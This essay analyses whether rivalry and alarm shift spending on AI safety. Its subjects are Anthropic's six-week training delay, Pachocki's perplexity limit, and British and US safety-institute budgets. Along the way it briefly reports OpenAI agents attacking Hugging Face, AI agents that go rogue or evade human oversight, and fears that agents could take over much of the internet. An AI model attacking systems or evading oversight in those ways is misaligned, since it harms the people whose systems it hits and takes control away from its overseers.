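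### OpenAI's code red

In December 2025, Altman declared a "code red" to improve ChatGPT. Google had just released Gemini 3, which beat OpenAI's model on independent tests, and Anthropic's Claude was getting better at writing code.

The Irish Times' *OpenAI's ChatGPT push triggers senior staff exits*, which draws on interviews with ten current and former employees, describes a wider shift of resources towards the language models behind ChatGPT. Researchers at OpenAI have to apply to senior executives for computing credits. People close to the company said that researchers working on anything other than language models often had their requests refused or got too few credits to test their ideas. The teams behind its image and video generators felt neglected.

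Jerry Tworek, a vice-president of research, left in January 2026 after the leadership rejected his requests for more staff and compute to study how models could keep learning over time. Pachocki reportedly disagreed with his scientific approach, so competition can't fully explain the refusal.

Mark Chen, OpenAI's chief research officer, rejected this account and said that long-term research still received most of the company's compute and investment. Both accounts could be accurate if OpenAI counts long-term work on language models as foundational research.

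The code red is evidence that competition can move research resources inside a company, but it doesn't show that safety work lost a measurable sum. The projects that reportedly lost resources were mainly capability research. The case closest to safety is that of Andrea Vallone, who led research on how models should behave and left for Anthropic. People familiar with her exit said OpenAI had given her an "impossible" mission to protect the mental health of users who became attached to ChatGPT. Harm to those users is real but far less severe than a catastrophe, and the newspaper doesn't report a cut to her budget.

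One former employee said OpenAI had "less of a luxury to slow down" because competitors could push ahead. This plausibly describes how people inside the company saw their choices, but it is one person's opinion.

### Why Amodei would slow down but not stop

Amodei saw China as close, careless and hostile, which are the three parts of rival threat perception. In February 2025, he said that if the United States and China were level, neither would be able to slow down for safety, according to Xataka's *El CEO de Anthropic avisa*. He also said that the Chinese company DeepSeek's model was the worst Anthropic had tested at blocking dangerous biological information. By January 2026, he was writing that "AI-enabled authoritarianism terrifies me", as Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reported.

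His answer in 2025 was to gain a two-year lead through export controls on chips, then use part of that time to work on safeguards. But a country has to race to build such a lead, and may then be reluctant to give up any of it for safety.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) says that in September 2026 he asked the whole industry to slow down because AI was speeding up its own development and OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a similar group of more capable agents could take over much of the internet.

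He had also become more optimistic about what a delay could achieve. He writes that when people proposed a pause in 2023, the models were too weak for anyone to learn much from studying them. He considers current models far more useful for safety research and thinks an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk. In the single-actor model's terms, his estimates of danger and tractability had both risen, so his new willingness to wait isn't a response to alarm alone.

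In his November essay, Amodei still calls a pause "both infeasible and undesirable". He gives three reasons: authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, the benefits are great, and he believes companies can build it safely. He says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise.

The second and third reasons would still apply if Anthropic had no competitors, so fear of China can't explain all of Amodei's opposition to a pause. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz asks Amodei to say plainly whether he would want an indefinite pause that included everyone. The September essay contains a partial answer. According to The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI's speed?*, it puts a full pause at the top of four possible levels of agreement with China.

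### Six weeks compared with the lead

Ortutay reported that Amodei calls the delay to Anthropic's next model "substantial" because American companies are rarely more than a few months apart and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. The table compares several delays with those leads, using three months for "a few months". The comparison assumes that the company makes no progress during the delay while its rivals continue at full speed.

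| Delay | Share of a 3-month lead over an American rival | Share of a 6-month lead over China | Share of a 12-month lead over China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six weeks | 46% | 23% | 12% |
| 90 days | 99% | 49% | 25% |
| One year | 400% | 200% | 100% |

A six-week delay could use up almost half of Anthropic's lead over another American company, but at most about a quarter of its lead over China. A company worried only about authoritarian states therefore has room for a longer delay, while one that also wants to stay ahead of OpenAI and Google has much less.

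The table overstates what Anthropic gave up, because the company kept improving and releasing other models. The 90-day wait that Amodei wants Congress to require would also set companies back less than it appears to. It would restrict only capability research, and it would apply to every American frontier company, so it wouldn't much change which of them is ahead.

The lead over China may be shorter than Amodei thinks. Yeni Şafak cites an Epoch AI estimate that freely downloadable models, the best-known of which are Chinese, trail closed ones by about four months. Six weeks would be about a third of that. In a policy paper about the US and China in 2028, Anthropic puts more weight on compute, where it says democracies have a substantial lead, but concedes that Chinese laboratories are not far behind in model intelligence.

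Six weeks is also only 6% to 12% of the year or two that Amodei thinks could greatly reduce the risk. By his figures, no American company has a large enough lead to take the rest of that time alone without China catching up or overtaking it. This is the best evidence that fear of rivals limits how much Anthropic will do for safety, although it relies on Amodei's account of his own reasons.

Anthropic warned investors in its prospectus that its precautions might make its models improve more slowly than those of less cautious companies. Yeni Şafak reports that models less than six months old supplied more than 80% of the previous quarter's revenue. According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic also presents using AI to build better AI as the core of its business plan in the filing, and claims it will lose to its rivals if it doesn't achieve this. Amodei has called doing this with no human involvement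 dangerous and ill-advised for any company.

Fear of rivals may even have been one reason for the training delay. Tech Trenches points out that the prospectus, published a month before Amodei's essay, had already disclosed a delay of "more than a month". The delay was meant to protect the model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, from theft. A company that fears a rival has a strong reason to wait for such protection, since theft could quickly erase its lead. The disclosure also means that careful investors knew about the delay before Anthropic listed its shares.

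In *The Race to What?*, Bauschard (2026) says Amodei asserts the danger of a Chinese lead more than he demonstrates it, though Bauschard agrees that the United States can't simply stop while China continues. He asks which capabilities matter, how large a lead would have to be, and how a slightly better model would produce military domination. If a small Chinese lead would do little harm, Anthropic could wait longer than six weeks.

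Karpf notes in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026) that Anthropic was winning the race when Amodei asked everyone to slow down. A slowdown that keeps the companies in their current order can benefit the leader. That is a good reason not to let Anthropic write the rules by itself, but it doesn't explain why the company would delay its own model first.

### What competitors released meanwhile

In September, Logan Kilpatrick of Google said the company was seeing early signs of AI improving itself. Google kept releasing models. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) counts four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November, though the site is a weak source. Google itself claims that the last of them ranked first on an index of coding agents.

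According to Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, had supported Amodei's September proposal. The later releases show that a company could endorse a slower industry without interrupting its sales. They don't prove that his support was empty, because Google had probably trained most of those models before he gave it.

Anthropic did the same. Tech Trenches lists Claude Opus 5.5, released ten days after the first essay, and Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, both released on 9 November. Anthropic did delay the general release of some newer models until it could detect misuse better. A competitor would have seen Anthropic releasing products steadily while saying that it had postponed a training run.

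Nobody outside Anthropic saw the original training date, and nobody outside will necessarily see the new one, as Tech Trenches complains. If rivals can't see a delay, it can't reassure them that they can slow down too.

### Agreements between rivals

If rivals slowed down together, each could spend time on safety without losing its place. Employees of competing companies signed the July 2026 letter *Pacing the Frontier*, whose name Amodei adopted for his own proposal. The letter gave each company some evidence that people inside its rivals shared its alarm, but a company can't tell from employees' signatures what a rival will do with its next training run.

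An agreement also needs something to measure. In ChinaTalk's *ModelTalk*, the AI researcher Nathan Lambert argues that nobody can measure the frontier, though he still likes the idea of pacing better than a pause.

Pachocki proposed a measure on 22 November. AI models write by predicting the next token, and perplexity measures how badly they predict it. The logarithm of perplexity falls as a model gives higher probabilities to the tokens that come next. The last column of this table converts the published figures into an average probability (a geometric mean, assuming natural logarithms).

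| Model | Log-perplexity | Average probability given to the correct token |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.99 | 37% |
| GPT-4 | 0.91 | 40% |
| Microsoft's MAI-2 Base | 0.82 | 44% |
| OpenAI model that began solving open mathematics problems | 0.76 | 47% |
| Range where Pachocki expects further transformative abilities | 0.68–0.70 | 50–51% |

Pachocki wants developers to agree on a limit and not cross it until they can understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough. One possible milestone is a replacement for monitors that read a model's written reasoning, according to The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI's Pachocki Proposes Perplexity as AI Safety Metric* (2026). The Straits Times' *OpenAI chief scientist urges industry limits on AI development* reported that he didn't say what the first limit should be or when it should start. Altman endorsed the idea, but so far it doesn't require anyone to wait or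 spend money.

A binding limit of this kind could make rivalry increase safety spending, because a company that wanted to pass the limit would first have to solve the monitoring problem. Each company has a reason to pay for that research if it must reach the milestone separately. But if one company's success would lift the limit for all of them, the others might wait for it to do the work, and its spending would crowd out theirs.

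Pachocki himself lists several weaknesses of perplexity as a limit. Companies use different test data, and later training can give a model new abilities without changing its perplexity. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, Mowshowitz points out that OpenAI's own figures show little difference between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, released almost three years apart. A limit based on perplexity alone would have missed most of the progress in those years.

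OpenAI published the figures even though, as Pachocki wrote, they gave competitors "a clearer picture of where we stand". He wrote that the need for shared safety measures mattered more. Alarm outweighed the fear of helping rivals here, but the case shows only that OpenAI would share information, not that it would accept a delay. Microsoft then published a comparable figure. Mowshowitz thinks securities law may prevent Anthropic from doing so until at least 14 December, because the company has just listed its shares.

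Agreements also face legal and political obstacles. Amodei says some kinds of coordination between companies would need government support, and The New Indian Express reports that his plan includes an exemption from competition law. *The trillion-dollar AI safety paradox* (Mills, 2026) reports that President Trump replied, "Whoever wins AI, WINS!" Alberto quotes China's Global Times calling the proposal an attempt to hold back Chinese AI.

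Verification is even harder between countries. The New Indian Express compares Amodei's speed limit with the 1963 treaty that banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water but not underground, where other countries could not reliably detect them. A data centre where an AI is training its successor looks the same from outside as one where an AI is answering users' questions.

### The race to the top

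Amodei thinks competition can also raise safety standards. In what he calls a "race to the top", Anthropic adopts a good practice, and its rivals copy it to attract the same recruits, customers and favourable press. If he is right, a company that fears falling behind would have a reason to spend more on safety.

Embedded evaluators are the best recent example. Amodei committed Anthropic to giving outside evaluators ongoing, employee-like access before any competitor had agreed to do so. Altman soon made the same commitment for OpenAI, and later that month the White House accord recommended similar steps for the industry. The order of events fits Amodei's theory. But OpenAI was also under pressure after the Hugging Face attack, and evaluators cost much less than delaying a model, especially since both companies limited the evaluators' access.

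Safety policies spread in a similar way. OpenAI published its first Preparedness Framework three months after Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, and Google DeepMind followed in May 2024. The British government had also asked leading developers to publish safety policies before its AI summit in November 2023, so the companies weren't only copying Anthropic.

Companies can copy exemptions as easily as good practices. OpenAI announced its rival clause ten months before Anthropic made its own pause depend on having a lead. There is no evidence that Anthropic took the idea from OpenAI, but competitors can make a lower standard seem reasonable, even if they might also reward a high one.

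None of these examples shows that a rival increased its safety budget because of something Anthropic did. Showing this would require the rival's budget figures from before and after it copied a practice, and a way to rule out pressure from governments and customers as the cause.

Amodei makes the larger claim that Anthropic's presence in the industry can lower the overall risk from AI. He admits that a leading company does more to push others towards better practices but also speeds up the whole field. Mowshowitz objects that Anthropic encourages its rivals to race for capability as well as for safety, which is a bad trade if even the best safety practices are inadequate. Claude's progress in coding, for example, was part of the pressure that led Altman to declare a code red at OpenAI.

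## Do governments and donors pay more once they are alarmed?

Governments and donors don't sell AI models, so they can pay for safety without losing customers to a competitor. They may still hold back because they fear a rival country or think the companies should pay. When they announce a large total, it may cover several years of spending.

### Britain's AI Security Institute

Britain founded its AI Safety Institute in 2023. In early 2025 the science ministry, DSIT, renamed it the AI Security Institute and called the change a "reset". That June, the government announced £240 million for the institute as part of a £2 billion plan for AI, according to Civil Service World's *Spending Review*.

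The institute's yearly budget was due to fall, although the announcement sounded like an expansion. DSIT (2025) planned to give the institute £66 million in 2025/26 and £60 million in each of the next four years, a cut of 9% before inflation. DSIT described the money as enough "to maintain current operations". The funding for those four years came to about 0.4% of the ministry's £58.5 billion research budget for the same period.

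Some of the institute's money goes to outside researchers. The UK government announced a £5 million Challenge Fund with grants of up to £200,000, enough for at least 25 projects.

DSIT published its plan in October 2025, before the summer's incidents, which makes it a useful baseline. On 24 October 2026, the government promised the institute an additional £120 million, in HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026). How much this raises the yearly budget depends on how many years it covers:

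| Period covered by the £120 million | Extra money per year | Yearly budget | Increase over the plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| One year | £120 million | £180 million | 200% |
| Three years | £40 million | £100 million | 67% |
| Four years | £30 million | £90 million | 50% |

In all three cases, the institute would get more than it did in 2025/26, so the increase would more than reverse the planned cut.

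The timing fits a response to alarm. The Prime Minister had recently given the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, a seat in cabinet. Twelve days before the announcement, Narayan said in *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI* (2026) that the government took warnings from AI companies and their employees "extremely seriously". On the same day, the Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026) said that the government was preparing for serious incidents involving AI agents and might strengthen a cyber security bill to cover systems that evade human oversight.

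Professional Security's *Budget comments* lists £40 million for a National Agentic Security Unit, which will investigate and respond to AI agents that go rogue. This item is hard to explain without the summer's incidents. *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*, an agency report in The Straits Times, also cites the incidents at OpenAI and Anthropic as background to the spending. It mentions a more recent emergency on 22 October, when governments and companies shut down websites after AI models found critical flaws in the programming language PHP. The Treasury announced its package only two days later, so it had probably settled most of the sums before the emergency.

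The government also had economic reasons to spend. The Treasury said that better security would give investors the confidence to build in Britain. Before the budget, techUK, which represents technology companies, had asked for more money for the institute, according to its *Budget Bytes*.

Most of the package does not make AI systems themselves safer. techUK counts at least £415 million for AI security out of a total of more than £700 million. Of that £415 million, £165 million is for biosecurity and £130 million is for two cyber defence projects. These could limit the harm from a dangerous AI system, but only the institute's £120 million, or 29% of the security money, pays mainly for studying and testing the systems. An alarmed government may therefore spend more on protecting people from AI than on making AI safer.

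### The American centre

The United States also founded an AI Safety Institute in 2023. Two years later the government turned it into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). According to the Commerce Department's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick*, the new centre would be "pro-innovation, pro-science". By October 2026 it had become the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI.

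The renamed centre received the same $10 million in each of the 2024, 2025 and 2026 financial years, according to Granted AI's *NIST's Quiet AI Safety Empire*, a vendor's blog post. IFP puts its operating budget at $15 million. The British institute's planned £60 million is more than four times even the higher figure, since a pound is worth more than a dollar.

Plans to give the centre more money predate the summer's incidents. According to FedScoop's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation*, Representative Jay Obernolte said in January 2026 that it probably needed close to $100 million a year, and Michael Kratsios, the White House's science director, told him it could "certainly benefit from more resources". On 25 June, the House Science Committee approved Obernolte's bill to authorise funding, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026).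 The committee's text would rename the centre again, as the Center for AI Security and Innovation.

In late November, House Republicans were still trying to pass a bill that offered the centre $100 million a year from 2027 to 2029, according to *Республиканцы в США пытаются закрепить слабое регулирование ИИ* (2026), a report in the Russian newspaper Vedomosti. Obernolte had given that figure six months before the incidents, so they can't have produced it, though they may make the bill easier to pass. Even if it passes, the bill would only authorise the spending, and Congress would have to provide the funds in a separate appropriations bill.

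In November, Senate appropriators warned that AI models could threaten the financial system by exploiting unknown software flaws at banks, and told the Treasury to brief them within 180 days. But their bill kept the Treasury's cybersecurity account at $59 million, the same as the year before, according to MeriTalk's *Senate Appropriators Back $5M in TMF Funding, Match House Proposal*. That account may not be the right place for money to protect private banks, but the concern led only to a request for information.

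Other parts of the government investigated. Mowshowitz describes a Senate hearing on rogue AI, an inquiry by the Federal Trade Commission and a subpoena from California's attorney general. An observer he quotes thought every senator at the hearing wanted new legislation and much stricter liability for AI developers. Such laws would cost the government little but could make companies spend far more, so an alarmed government can have a larger effect than its own budget shows.

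The centre itself seems to have weakened. In November it had no permanent leader and had stopped publishing its research, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026). Head Topics' *U.S. AI Safety Center CAISSI Halts Public Research Amid Leadership Void*, a less reliable source, adds that the government fired one director within days in April and that the next resigned after a few months. The White House also planned to move three of the centre's senior officials to its own staff. An official said this would bring the centre's leadership closer to decisions on AI, according to CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House*. Critics fear that the move will let politics influence the centre's findings.

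The United States is a poor test of whether alarm raises spending, because President Trump repeatedly called the warnings a hoax. Congress may also respond later. Democrats won both houses in November, and Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) report in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* that the party's incoming committee leaders have promised to investigate AI companies. The new Congress doesn't meet until January 2027, so its first budget decisions will come at least five months after the attack on Hugging Face.

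### What the contest with China changed

American officials usually describe AI as a race. The White House says in *America's Super Intelligence Initiatives* that the country intends to win it. In October, Trump created a Super Intelligence Force to keep the United States in the lead, according to Hindustan Times' *After White House accord, Trump announces formation of Super Intelligence Force*. The companies' promise days earlier to work with independent auditors was voluntary.

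The centre's budget was $10 million both before and after it dropped "safety" from its name and changed its stated purpose. The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Explanatory Statement for Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies Appropriations Bill, 2027* has a similar emphasis, listing AI research at the centre's parent agency among projects that "enhance American competitiveness".

Much larger sums go to competition. The same bill gives $414.2 million to the Bureau of Industry and Security to protect advanced technology from "foreign adversaries", according to the Senate Appropriations Committee's summary, *Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies, 2027*. That is about 41 times the centre's $10 million, although much of the bureau's work has nothing to do with AI. Kovac (2026) reported in *U.S. pledges $5 billion to boost AI in government-backed scientific research* that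 the government made this pledge in July, even though it expected overall research funding to fall in 2027.

Rivalry can also be an argument for a larger safety budget. IFP estimates that the centre needs at least $84 million a year to do all the work assigned to it in the administration's AI plan, and argues that this is a national security bargain because it is the price of one F-35A fighter jet. This argument could persuade politicians who don't fear losing control of AI, but they might want the money spent on studying foreign models instead of preventing accidents.

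Some in Congress think the rivalry with China leaves room for caution. At the Senate hearing, one senator argued that the two countries weren't really racing, because China would stop any AI system it couldn't control. Another said that China didn't care about human life. Both had heard the same evidence about rogue AI, but they would probably expect very different results from an American slowdown.

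### How many people work on safety?

A September 2025 count estimated that about 1,100 full-time-equivalent staff worked on AI safety, up from 400 in 2022. Technical staff rose from 300 to 600, and staff in areas such as policy and advocacy from 100 to 500. The compiler found organisations with the help of an AI research tool, checked their websites and estimated how many people at each worked on safety.

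The public institutes made up only about 12% of the count, with 75 people at Britain's institute, 50 at the European Union's AI Office and ten at the American centre. Narayan says the British institute had over a hundred technical experts a year later, more than twice the 50 technical staff in the count. The institute may have grown, or he may have used a broader definition.

Some readers thought the estimates were too high, and others thought they were too low. The list counts 25 people at a Cambridge research centre, but an employee there thought that perhaps a quarter of them worked on risks from very powerful AI. An academic said the count missed many university researchers who work on safety but don't use the label. The list also includes Apart Research twice, with ten staff in one entry and 40 in the other.

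The count also covers some company staff, including 25 people at OpenAI. A member of OpenAI's board testified the following year that the number was roughly 200, eight times as many. Hiring could explain some of the difference, but probably not most of it.

The number of technical staff began rising quickly around 2020, well before AI executives publicly warned of extinction in 2023. The number of policy and advocacy staff began growing faster around 2023, which is consistent with a response to alarm, but a steady increase since 2010 fits the figures almost as well. At the 21% annual growth rate in the compiler's model, the 620 technical staff in the 2025 data would have grown to about 750 by September 2026 without any incidents, so only a count well above 750 would suggest that the incidents had drawn more people into the field.

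### Buying influence

Some alarmed donors pay for politics instead of research. Curi (2026) reports in *AI safety money floods into political races* that AI safety groups and individual donors spent $48 million on American races in the 2026 election cycle. The donors included researchers at OpenAI and Redwood Research. Over the same two years, Congress gave the federal AI centre about $20 million, less than half as much.

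Election advertisements don't make any AI system safer, so this spending isn't safety investment in the strict sense. It could still be worth the money. Tom's Hardware estimates that Anthropic spent at least $5.93 billion on training, research and internal computing in the first half of 2026. A law that moved 1% of that to safety would redirect about $59 million in six months at one company, more than the donors spent on the whole election. But the donors can't know whether their candidates will win, or whether the winners will pass such a law.

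The donors also gave more because they feared a political opponent. Jacob Eliosoff, who runs a cryptocurrency fund, told Curi that he began giving after he saw the early fundraising of Leading the Future, a political group backed by technology executives and investors. Other donors said their main fear was that the industry's money would silence candidates.

Alarm also reduced spending on the other side. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, cancelled a planned second donation of $25 million to Leading the Future, partly because of a revolt among OpenAI's employees. The cancelled donation was more than half of what the safety donors spent. Leading the Future still had more than $31 million at the end of June.

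Guardrails Alliance, one of the safety donors' groups, had raised $11.7 million by October. Some Democrats complained that it opposed members of their party and could help elect Republicans who were less interested in regulation. The Democratic victories in November don't show that the safety donors' money worked, because voters had many other reasons for their choices.

### Does outside money replace company money?

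According to an argument published in September 2026, AI companies do as much safety work as their commercial interests justify, so when a donor pays for research they would have funded anyway, the companies spend less and the total stays the same. On this argument, the effect became more important after the attack on Hugging Face, because customers and lawsuits gave companies better reasons to pay for safety themselves.

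The single-actor model shows how this would happen. In the earlier example, a company that faces a 10% risk and bears a quarter of society's loss wants total safety spending of 4.5. If an incident makes it expect to bear half the loss, it wants 18.3. It doesn't care who pays, so it adds only enough to bring the total up to that amount:

| Donor spends | Total if the company bears a quarter of the loss | Total if it bears half |
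|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.5 | 18.3 |
| 4.5 | 4.5 | 18.3 |
| 10 | 10 | 18.3 |
| 20 | 20 | 20 |

A donation of 10 raises total spending by 5.5 before the incident and by nothing after it. The loss from crowding out cannot exceed what the company would have spent without the donation, so it is small where companies would spend almost nothing. This is an argument for funding ambitious research without an obvious commercial use, ways of verifying treaties, and political campaigns.

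The table assumes that the donor's work is a perfect substitute for the company's, which is often untrue. A company can't replace an independent evaluator by testing its own models, since outsiders have less reason to trust the result. Donor-funded research can also make safety work cheaper. If it produces a free tool that halves the cost of each unit, a company that bears a quarter of the loss would want 18.3 units instead of 4.5, and its spending would double to about 9.2.

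Public money may attract company resources in the same way. OpenAI and Anthropic promised Britain's new £100 million AI Biosecurity Lab up to £200 million in credits for using their models. These credits could be new support for safety, or they could replace help the companies would have given to other researchers.

The second part of the argument is more troubling. Visible failures worry governments and the public, which leads to stricter rules and larger budgets, so research that prevents small failures could delay that response and leave everyone less prepared for a large one. Britain's new spending after the summer's incidents gives this some support. But nobody can choose how large the next failure will be, and even on this argument, strong controls become essential once AI systems could take over. Donors who held back useful precautions in the hope that an accident would prompt a stronger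 response would be seriously risking other people's lives.

A good test of crowding out would need company safety budgets divided by topic, from before and after a change in outside funding that was unrelated to the companies' plans, such as a cut caused by a donor's investment losses. Suppose a donor who loses money stops paying $20 million a year for research on monitoring AI agents. If companies then raise their spending on monitoring by $15 million a year more than their spending on a similar topic that kept its donors, they have replaced three-quarters of the lost money, which suggests the donor had been crowding them out. If their spending on monitoring grows no faster than their spending on the other topic, the donor was paying for work the companies would not have done.
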